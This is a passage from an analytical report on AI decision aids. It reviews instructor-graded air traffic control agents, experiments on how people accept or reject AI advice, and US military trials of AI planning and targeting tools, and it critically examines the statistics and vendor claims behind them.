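The written comments explain much of Hawk's progress. In January, three aircraft failed to leave the sector at the agreed height, and one missed by so much that it involved two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried sending this aircraft round in a circle to give it time to reach its height. Hawk's plans also seemed short-term. Its developers changed its rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier, moved aircraft into position in advance and gave more priority to exit heights. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

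Cannon, interviewed in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, attributed one agent's January failure to a lack of processing power. The researchers had to limit how far ahead it could plan so that it could keep up with the exam, and he considered its underlying design sound. He may be right about the agent he meant, but Hawk improved because its developers changed its logic.

### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

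Neither agent let two aircraft come closer together than the legal minimum in the runs that the safety comments describe. Hawk still drew criticism for one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues don't say which round this criticism came from, but Hawk failed on safety in both. Falcon's assessor also noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety.

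To ensure separation, a controller gives clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if nobody gives another instruction and the aircraft do not perform as expected. Suppose one aircraft is level at 31,000 feet. A second is at 28,000 feet, needs to reach 34,000, and will cross the first one's path in three minutes. If the second aircraft climbs at the usual 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 3,000 feet above the first when they cross. A controller who clears it straight to 34,000 feet relies on that rate. If the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be just 600 feet above the first. A trainee learns to clear the second aircraft to 30,000 feet first, which leaves the required 1,000 feet however fast it climbs, and to allow the rest of the climb once the two have passed.

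If the second aircraft happens to climb normally, both methods end with no loss of separation. A score that counted only losses would rate them equally, and one that also rewarded efficiency would rate the riskier clearance higher because the aircraft reaches its height sooner. An instructor sees the difference in risk as soon as the agent issues the clearance.

A few more runs would not have revealed the problem either. Suppose each of these gambles has a 2% chance of ending in a loss of separation. Six of them would then pass without a loss 89% of the time, but at the exam's rate of six in 90 minutes, a loss would occur about once every 12 and a half hours. The exam was also an unusually poor place to count losses, because the twin was imitating the college's simulator, which leaves out the natural variation in how aircraft perform, so a clearance that relied on a normal climb would have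 worked every time.

Software can look for such gambles too. Keane and colleagues list a "technical safety" measure, which projects each aircraft forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether separation would hold with no further instructions. Developers could also use the twin's learned performance model to repeat one clearance with hundreds of different climb rates and count how many end badly. They can check such measures against the instructors' comments, and would have reason to doubt any measure that passed all six clearances the instructors criticised.

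Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. It was close by the number of areas passed, but Hawk failed the area that the profession puts first. An agent that gives an unsafe clearance every 15 minutes would make a poor adviser, because the controller would have to check everything it proposed.

### What the exam could not reach

Expert examination is strongest where good practice is hard to express as a formula. The instructors could recognise a short-sighted plan even when it worked, and say what a better controller would have done. They also held the agent to a standard that people have to meet, which is more informative than a score its developers invented.

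The weakness is the small number of cases. Each agent handled 90 minutes of traffic per round. The college has 12 versions of the assessment, and Keane and colleagues think an agent should eventually face all of them. The researchers describe only three exam exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same three in August, its developers had already read detailed comments on its mistakes in them, so part of its improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

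The exam also left out two of the six areas in which trainees earn grades, communication and human factors. Agents sent their clearances as data and could send several at once, whereas a controller has to speak to pilots one at a time on a shared frequency and check that each repeats the instruction correctly. Human factors includes how trainees recover from their mistakes. Even in coordination, where Falcon passed in January, the twin had filled in the agreements with neighbouring sectors beforehand, so agents had to meet them but never had to negotiate them.

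A human exam also leaves some abilities untested because people who reach it nearly always have them. An instructor who passes a trainee knows, for example, that the trainee can understand a pilot's unexpected question and will notice if the radar picture makes no sense. An agent could pass the same exercises without these abilities. Besides, a pass in Area Basic only qualifies a trainee for more advanced training, not for controlling real aircraft.

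Instructors may also mark down good decisions that look strange. Carvell and colleagues say Hawk got higher marks for controlling because it was based on experts' own techniques, while Falcon tended to prefer highly optimised paths to orderly, repeatable ones. If Falcon's paths were sometimes better, that would have been hard to tell from the exam. Familiar solutions are still useful from an adviser, though, because a controller with a few seconds to decide can check them more easily than novel ones.

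Finally, the exam was set in Medway, not London. It used the twin's copy of the college simulator, which does not depend on the learned performance model, so the grades do not measure that model's accuracy. An earlier trial was closer to real conditions. Karp and Iannotta report that an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the traffic above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and the Turing Institute called the results "promising", but both are much weaker evidence than a set of grades.

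### Later work and the planned live trial

The next big step was to be a live "shadow" trial in 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, an agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers on duty and direct digital copies of their aircraft, and the researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two national prizes for the project but mentions no such trial, and no results appear to have come out since.

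A shadow trial would test conditions that the exam could not, including real sectors, late or missing data, and forecast rather than reconstructed winds. Keane and colleagues want the twin to detect stale data and traffic outside the conditions it was built for, and to warn the agent when its predictions are no longer reliable. The comparison with human controllers would still be partly hypothetical, because the twin would have to predict how aircraft would have flown under the agent's instructions. The learned performance model and the missing thresholds in its assurance case would therefore matter a great deal.

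Other uses have moved faster. NATS (2026) reports that it used BLADE, a platform developed from the project's twin, to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. The researchers have also released Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, an open-source twin, and are running a competition for outside developers to build agents with it. NATS cannot publish its exam exercises, so Carvell and colleagues plan an open set of similar difficulty. Other groups could then repeat this kind of test if they can find qualified instructors to mark it.

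Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents, but published grades cover only Hawk and Falcon. One of the others learned by trial and error in simulation. It features in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of how such an agent might advise a controller handling live traffic. In this imagined trial, the agent has passed the exam and recommends clearances, which the controller can accept, change or reject. According to the case study, explanations could help the controller stay alert but would also take up attention when there are only seconds to decide.

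Carvell and colleagues wrote that the tools in use around the world warn controllers of conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. That description may soon be outdated. In October, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) reported on AI software that the company Air Space Intelligence is building for the US Federal Aviation Administration as part of an overhaul of its air traffic control system.

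## Experiments with people who receive the advice

The controllers' exam tested whether software could direct aircraft well, but no controller had to decide whether to accept its instructions. In other experiments, researchers gave people advice and recorded what they did with it. None used a full digital twin. The advice came from decision aids connected to a simulated plant, a set of recorded alerts or a game, so the results are about how people respond to advice, not how accurate twins are.

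### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They were master's students in chemical engineering and some staff who knew the process, with an average age of 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23 and added one tool at a time:

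- The baseline group had an unfiltered alarm list and paper procedures.
- The filter group had software that removed less important alarms, and paper procedures.
- The screen group had the filter, and procedures on screen.
- The AI group had the filter, the on-screen procedures and an AI adviser.

Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and she had to switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump's power in the meantime. In the hardest, the cooling failed in the section that recovers heat from the reactor, and alarms flooded the screen. She had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test, by when a colleague in the field would have repaired the fault.

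*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the adviser, which combines two models. One is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that engineers built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. It uses the plant's readings to work out how likely each fault is, then ranks the possible actions by their average result across those faults, as the pump twin ranked its three options by average delay. The adviser then names the likely cause and shows only the procedure steps that fit the current situation, sometimes before the first alarm sounds.

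For steps that need an exact setting, the adviser uses neural networks trained by trial and error, with a higher reward the closer the process stayed to its target. Each network specialises in one kind of fault and runs only when the influence diagram detects that fault.

It is hard to see why a neural network produced a particular value, so the designers added a check. The influence diagram gives a range, and the screen shows the network's value only if it falls within that range. If the range for a valve is 40% to 50% open and the network gives 46%, the operator sees 46%. If the network gives 62%, she sees only the procedure and the range. The check catches out-of-range values but would probably miss a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram would then select the wrong network and check its value against the wrong range.

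The fairest test of the adviser compares the AI group with the screen group, which had everything except the adviser. The researchers analysed 21 people in each group. In the table, p is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adviser had no effect.

| AI group compared with screen group | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
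| Time to first control action | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time to recover | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Does not apply |
| Number of alarms | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.386) |
| Severity of the outcome | No difference (p = 1) | Milder (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.276) |
| Share of people who failed | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.176) |

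The adviser made people faster at handling the two easier faults and led to milder outcomes in one of them, but it did not clearly reduce failures for any fault. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" at the easier faults, but they graded it by recovery time, so this repeats the speed result.

The researchers made nearly 100 comparisons like these across the four groups, so about five would have p below 0.05 by chance. The speed results are far too strong to be explained this way, but the evidence that the alarm filter reduced failures in the alarm flood (p = 0.034) is less secure.

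For the alarm flood, the researchers also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which rank the groups differently:

| Estimated chance of success in the alarm flood | Baseline | Filter | Screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The regression appears to treat the group number, from 1 to 4, as a quantity with a single effect, so it tends to produce a steady rise or fall across the groups even if the middle groups don't fit that pattern. The Bayesian network can treat each group separately, but each group had only 21 to 23 people. Amazu and colleagues suggest that filtered alarms with paper procedures may work best in complex situations. That is possible, but the experiment is too small to show whether the adviser helps or hinders in an alarm flood.

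Abbas and colleagues report on workload and awareness for 47 people, some with the adviser and some without (the two group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48). These are almost certainly the screen and AI groups again, because the simulator, faults and tools match, and the participants' labels go up to 96. The study should therefore not be counted as a second experiment.

People with the adviser reported a lower workload. They also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract says it rose. The researchers compared averages on a chart without testing whether the differences could be due to chance, so neither finding is firm. Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the full procedures. Some followed the suggestions alone, while others checked them against the procedures. People who strayed further from the suggested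 values took longer to recover, but people who were already struggling may have been more likely to stray.

Lower awareness would matter most when the adviser was wrong, but this experiment could not test that case because the researchers treated the adviser's suggestions as the best possible.

### Chat or dashboard

Many developers now add a chatbot to their decision aids so that operators can ask questions instead of searching through charts. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with dashboards in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one of the two tools to examine the same invented year of factory data. They did three tasks, the first of which was to find the day of lowest consumption, while the last required combining many pieces of information.

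| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between chat (76%) and the dashboard (73%, p = 0.188). As the tasks got harder, chat's results worsened relative to the dashboard's in both accuracy (p = 0.022) and time (p < 0.001). Participants felt that chat was less work (p < 0.001), although this advantage had shrunk by more than half by the hardest task.

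Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is good at fetching one fact, but that a complex question requires the user to remember, compare and check earlier answers. A dashboard keeps the figures in view. Practice could also explain part of the pattern, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and dashboard users may have been getting used to the screen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by the time of the experiment. A newer one might do much better on the hard task, though the user would still have to check its answer.

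The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's (p = 0.438). They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first check its answer with another tool (p = 0.009). These are stated intentions, and the experiment did not measure how often anyone accepted a wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues did measure this in their drone experiment. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. One group saw only the software's verdicts. Another could use a dashboard to explore explanations, such as which measurements had most influenced a verdict. A third group could ask a chatbot for the same explanations. Everyone gave a judgement before and after using their interface.

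| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% | 0.011 |
| Switched to the software's verdict when only the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% | 0.004 |
| Switched to the software's verdict when only the person was right | 43% | 71% | 89% | < 0.001 |

Both kinds of explanation made people agree with the software more. This probably improved their accuracy, since the software was usually right, but it also led them to abandon correct judgements. The chat users scored barely higher than the 70% they would have achieved by following the software every time.

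Taken at face value, the averages suggest that people gain from the extra switching with such explanations only if cases where the software alone is right are much more common than cases where they alone are right. With the dashboard, right switches rose by 15 percentage points and wrong ones by 28, so the first kind of case has to be about twice as common as the second. With the chatbot, the rises were 13 and 46 points, so the ratio has to be about 3.5.

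The evidence that explanations increased right switches may be weaker than reported. The p-values come from a test statistic, H, which was 38 for the wrong switches. With 57 people and averages as spread out as these, H should be roughly 10. The researchers may have counted several measurements from each person as independent. An H of 10 would still be clear evidence that explanations increased wrong switches, but the same rough calculation gives an H between 1 and 2 for the right switches, which could easily be chance.

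### Explaining the advice or showing the situation

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared explanations with another kind of help. The study recruited 180 people online to play the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. For each of ten landings, participants studied six charts of a probe's planned descent and decided whether to go ahead. They then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final decision, with no time limit. The "AI" was a script that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather.

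One group of participants saw only the charts and the recommendation. A second group also got a one-sentence explanation that named the charts the recommendation was based on. A third group saw information about the weather, navigation and entry angle before the charts, and a fourth got both this information and the explanation.

Participants with no extra help made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for those with any of the aids (F = 8.79, p < 0.0001, where an F near 1 would mean no real difference between groups). Accuracy did not differ clearly between the aids. Participants with any aid tended to agree more often with right recommendations and less often with wrong ones.

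People who saw only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often than those who saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh report F = 3.47 and p < 0.0001 for the differences between groups. An F of that size in an experiment of this size corresponds to a p of about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than they state.

The context group had a big advantage that operators may not have. The script failed in certain weather, and the context screens showed the weather, so participants had the information they needed to find its errors. The developers of a real twin often do not know what causes its errors, so they cannot choose the right context to show. The comparison also reuses data from earlier experiments for two of the four groups, so differences between people recruited at different times could have affected the results.

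These results seem more encouraging than the earlier evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and the spacecraft experiment probably fits that case. Its participants had to get five of six practice landings right before they could continue, and their adviser was right only 60% of the time. The drone software was harder to improve on. People with the dashboard did 4 points better than the software alone would have, and those who saw only its verdicts did 8 points worse.

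### Correcting the wrong decision after a loss

In the drone and spacecraft experiments, each decision was separate from the others. But operators often make a series of decisions and learn the results much later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this situation with a naval battle game and analysed the play of 26 people.

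Each player had five aircraft to protect one carrier and attack another. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Each person played six games and saw a score after each one.

Neither adviser's strategy was the best available. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored higher when they sent them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less, so after a bad game a player should have looked first at her defence. But players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing their defence. They did this much more often after bad games than after good ones (p = 0.002). After heavy losses they also became more cautious in general (p = 0.043), though there was no clear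 change after mild losses (p = 0.135).

Parakh and Feigh conclude from the players' actions that the players blamed the wrong decision. This is plausible, but some may have held aircraft back out of general caution, without blaming either adviser. The analysis also pools several games from each player, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values indicate.

A chief engineer with a pump twin could make the same mistake. Suppose the pump fails because the twin forecast too little wear, and she responds by distrusting its fault diagnosis, which was correct. She will then override good diagnoses and keep following bad forecasts. To avoid this, the crew would have to trace the failure to a particular step, and the twin would have to record its output at each step.

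### Military judgements

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

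This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators overconfident in it. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different amounts of experience, so something else about the people with a little experience may explain their behaviour.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. All of them study military technology and learn to work with AI. The researchers think this training probably helped but accept that they cannot prove it.

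Timing is another possible explanation. The public had answered the survey by mid-2023, and over the next two years many people got used to chatbots and their mistakes. The cadets also chose to take part, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a more extreme case. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation with ambiguous images. A robot or an on-screen character then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their judgements when it disagreed, although a random objection contains no information about the target. The robot's physical presence made no difference. The most humanlike virtual character earned modestly more trust than the least humanlike.

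People can sound much more sceptical when they describe their own attitudes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody in the group with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Perhaps people trust machines to recognise targets but not to make moral choices. They may also be poor at predicting their own behaviour.

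### Comparing the remedies

Designers have several ideas for helping people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. These experiments provide much more evidence about explanations than about the other ideas.

| Remedy | Where researchers tried it | Following right advice | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations on a dashboard | Drone alerts | Perhaps more | Much more |
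| Explanations by chat | Drone alerts | Perhaps more | Even more |
| One-sentence explanation | Spacecraft landing | More | Less |
| Context before the advice | Spacecraft landing | More | Less |
| Stated confidence | Naval game | No separate result | No separate result |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Drones, spacecraft, aircraft | No comparison group | No comparison group |
| Training with the adviser's failures | None of these experiments | Not tested | Not tested |

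Explanations had opposite effects on wrong advice in the two experiments, most likely because people could check the explanations in only one of them. When the spacecraft script was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation. The participant had just studied those charts, with the dangerous regions shaded. The drone software's explanations were about technical features of network traffic and flight, which few people could judge. People may have taken an explanation they could not check as further support for the verdict.

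On this view, "flow has fallen and so has the pressure difference, which suggests worn seals" is a useful explanation for a chief engineer because she can check both gauges, while a list of the vibration frequencies that most influenced a neural network is not useful to her. But neither experiment was designed to test this idea, and the two differed in many other ways.

The experiments cannot show whether stated uncertainty helps. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts for which the software's confidence did not predict whether it was right. In the naval game, half the players saw how confident each adviser was, but the analysis combines them with those who did not. The confidence figure would have been hard to use anyway because, unlike a tested probability of failure, it measured how strongly the network preferred its chosen action and not how often such actions succeed.

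Most of these researchers asked people to decide before seeing the advice so that they could detect a change of mind. No group saw the advice first, so these results can't show how much deciding first helps. It is clearly not enough alone, since the chat users decided first and still gave up 89% of the correct judgements that the software contradicted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest designs that also make users examine the evidence before they can accept a verdict.

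The cadets had a general education in AI, and the spacecraft participants had six practice rounds with feedback in training. Neither experiment compared people who had seen an adviser fail during training with people who had not. That comparison would be valuable, because an operator who has seen the twin make an error because of a fouled flow meter may recognise the problem next time.

### From students to experienced crews

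Most participants were students, online recruits or video-game players. The 134 managers had relevant jobs, but they spent less than half an hour with a fictional factory. None of these experiments tested a working crew on a system the crew had used for months.

Experienced operators might reject bad advice more often, because they know things about their plant that are missing from the twin. In the chemical plant experiment, training and familiarity did not help predict who would fail once the researchers accounted for workload and awareness. But nearly all the participants were beginners, so the differences in experience were probably too small to matter.

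Long experience with a good system could also have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The drone software was wrong about 30% of the alerts and the spacecraft script about 40% of the landings, so participants had plenty of chances to notice mistakes, whereas a crew whose twin has been right for a year has much less reason to check it.

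Working conditions in the experiments also differed from those in real operations. Participants worked alone and, if they were wrong, lost at most some extra pay or a game. A real crew is responsible for lives and equipment, which might make its members more careful or more reluctant to depart from official advice. They can question one another, but they may also be tired or busy. In the chemical plant experiment, a fault occurred within minutes, whereas a real crew might wait months for one.

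For these reasons, figures such as the 89% should not be used to predict how often a trained crew would accept bad advice. The comparisons between interfaces are more likely to carry over, at least in direction, because each compared similar people doing the same task. Fluent text probably persuades experts as well as students, but how much it sways experts is unknown.

Testing this with experienced crews would be slow. Suppose a crew receives ten recommendations a week from a twin that is wrong 1% of the time. The crew would see a wrong recommendation about once every ten weeks and would need nearly four years to see 20. Researchers would have to plant wrong advice in the simulator where the crew already trains, but rarely enough that the crew does not come to expect it.

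## What trials, audits and surveys of systems in use have found

Trained crews have also tried some of these aids. In 2025 the US Air Force ran trials of planning software for its battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft during a mission. In these trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams, mostly from private companies, built tools for one part of the crews' job. The Air Force then compared the results with what people produced alone.

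None of the tools was a digital twin. They worked on invented scenarios, with no data feed from real aircraft. The trials therefore show how well software can propose plans under pressure, but they did not test how well a model tracks a particular machine.

### Battle plans by people and by software

| Sprint | With software | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: a mix of problems, from strikes to refuelling | Three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate | Baseline |
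| July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
| September 2025: complete courses of action | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |

The April results come from an Air Force press release that Breaking Defense reported. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters the July times, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The September figures come from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

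Officials described the quality of the July plans differently. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a press release by Henley, rated the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Days later, General Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

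Both accounts can be true, because "on par" compares the software with people, who also make mistakes. In September, 48% of the people's plans were viable. That was a different task, so the figure doesn't apply to July, but it shows that software can match a crew and still produce many bad plans. The tools may also have varied. Henley reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

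Even a modest error rate matters when a tool generates so many options. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, each tool would have produced about 1,800 invalid ones.

The time the software saves depends on how many options an officer has to check. Suppose each check takes two minutes and 70% of the options are sound. If she needs only one sound plan, she will find it in about three minutes on average. If she wants to compare all ten options, checking them will take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three of their own.

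General Claude described the errors as subtle, so she would also miss some. If she catches 60% of the flawed options and never rejects a sound one, about 15% of those she approves will be flawed, compared with 30% if she accepted plans of the same quality unchecked, whether from people or software.

### Why 97% against 48% is hard to interpret

The September result looks much more decisive. Even if each side had produced only 33 plans, a difference of 32 viable plans to 16 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the two percentages measure different kinds of performance, under conditions that favoured the software.

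The comparison sets the best tool's 97% against typical human performance of 48%. Henley's account omits figures for the other tools and the best crew, as well as the number of plans the assessors judged. The reported times are also slightly inconsistent with the official claim of "up to 90%" faster, because a plan made in under a minute would be at least 95% faster than one made in 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, with an hour to solve them. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one junior member had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. Everyone received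 about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People tended to forget this material under pressure, while the best software retained it.

The company behind the 97% figure had prepared those documents for its tool by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. That preparation is legitimate engineering, but a wartime headquarters would need someone to repeat it whenever the information changed. A fairer comparison would give a crew the same cleaned-up data and an afternoon to practise with it.

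The September trial also provides little evidence about whether developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as an airfield closing themselves. A tool could score 97% on such a test even if it chose infrared weapons on cloudy days.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting this step to one minute would shorten the process by about 7%.

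DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 trial in which the Air Force used one tool to identify objects, another to match them with weapons or other capabilities, and another to generate plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. That is a big gain if the results were sound, but the Air Force was still analysing the data.

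Joining tools together also lets errors accumulate. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only 73% of cases. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because a later tool could reject an impossible target, or too optimistic, because it could turn a mistaken identification into a convincing plan.

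### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

DASH tools help crews who have minutes to decide, whereas a theatre headquarters may spend weeks on a plan. Its staff have to combine information about bridges, ports, ammunition and much else from incompatible computer systems, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began the Thunderforge programme to speed up this work with AI. Scale AI, one of the programme's contractors, advertises a large time saving in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

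The 36% is a vendor's figure, and the advertisement gives no method for it. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about the same company's e-book, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". Planning teams in that testing reportedly finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. The summary doesn't name the organisation or give the number of teams.

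If that description is right, the advertisement overstates the result. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, in which staff work out what their orders require, what forces they have and what constraints they face. The advertisement claims the same percentage for "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole. If mission analysis takes 30 hours of a 100-hour planning process, cutting it by 36% saves about 11 hours, or 11% of the total. The advertised figure would be right only if the other stages were shortened by a similar proportion.

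Thunderforge has not yet been shown to use a digital twin. Scale AI writes that its agents "will be designed to run" thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test plans. Those simulations would count as digital twins only if they were kept up to date with data about particular military forces.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a small trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. It compared 14 students who did mission analysis by hand with two who built language-model agents to do it. One agent analysed the orders, another analysed the enemy and terrain, and others combined the results into a briefing. The 14 students took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours in total. The pair took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, or about 4 person-hours.

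Weist and Kepley scored the faster briefing as 60% equivalent to the students' version, or 90% excluding the slides that relied on graphics. The agents could describe a map but not draw one, and they left out risk assessments because they had not been told to include them. If people produced the missing 40% at the original rate, the total would be about 32 person-hours, still less than half of what the larger group needed.

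However, there was only one team on each side, and the two people who used AI may have been unusually good at it. The score is also hard to interpret because 100% meant an exact match with the students' work, so a better problem statement would lose marks for being different. Weist and Kepley did find the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but their article doesn't mention independent judges.

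### What US forces and NATO were using in 2026

The most widely used aid in this group is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines satellite images, radar, ship and aircraft tracks, and intelligence on one screen, and uses image recognition to pick out possible targets. NATO's military command bought a version in 2025.

Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes how US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, used Maven during the war with Iran. When the war began in February, the command put data scientists on the operations floor, where they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One searched diplomatic cables for news that could affect transport, such as restrictions on flying over a country. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a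 summary of the past 24 hours, including how many movements were late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said the summary had previously taken four or five people hours to prepare.

This evidence comes from real operations, which the trials cannot offer, but its source is the official responsible for the tools, and it concerns speed. Samuelson wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. General Claude had said that even two weeks did not leave enough time for all the necessary checks on the DASH tools. A summary is less dangerous than an attack plan, but a summary that omits a new overflight ban could still send an aircraft the wrong way.

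The command could check for omissions with fairly little work. If someone read 150 randomly chosen cables that the software had left out and found none that mattered, the command could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the omitted cables were important.

The claims about combat are harder to check. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He may be right, but counting saved aircraft requires knowing how many the enemy would have hit without the tool, which operating records alone can't show.

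Targeting aids are also becoming faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes an intended speed rather than a measured one. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that such systems may work faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The checking-time calculation for the DASH tools also applies here, except that an error could kill civilians.

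Other tools are still experimental. The NATO Innovation Hub has evaluated Onebrief, a digital planning tool, using unclassified scenarios. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, which its developers hope will cut some planning from hours or days to seconds.

| Aid | Evidence | Does it rest on a twin? |
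|---|---|---|
| DASH tools | Comparisons with trained crews in invented battles | No |
| Thunderforge | Vendor's figure of 36%, with no published method | Not shown; simulations described as future work |
| Staff college agents | One team against another | No; they worked from documents |
| Maven at Transportation Command | An official's account of use in war | No; live data, but summaries of past events |
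| Onebrief | NATO evaluation on unclassified scenarios | Not shown |
| COA-GPT | Army experiments | Not shown |

Maven is the closest to a digital twin. Its software links each record to the aircraft, port or piece of equipment it describes, and live data keep the records current. This resembles a digital shadow, but a summary of yesterday's flights doesn't predict anything. An application that forecast tomorrow's delays and compared routes would be much closer to a twin.

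### Maintenance forecasts without measured results

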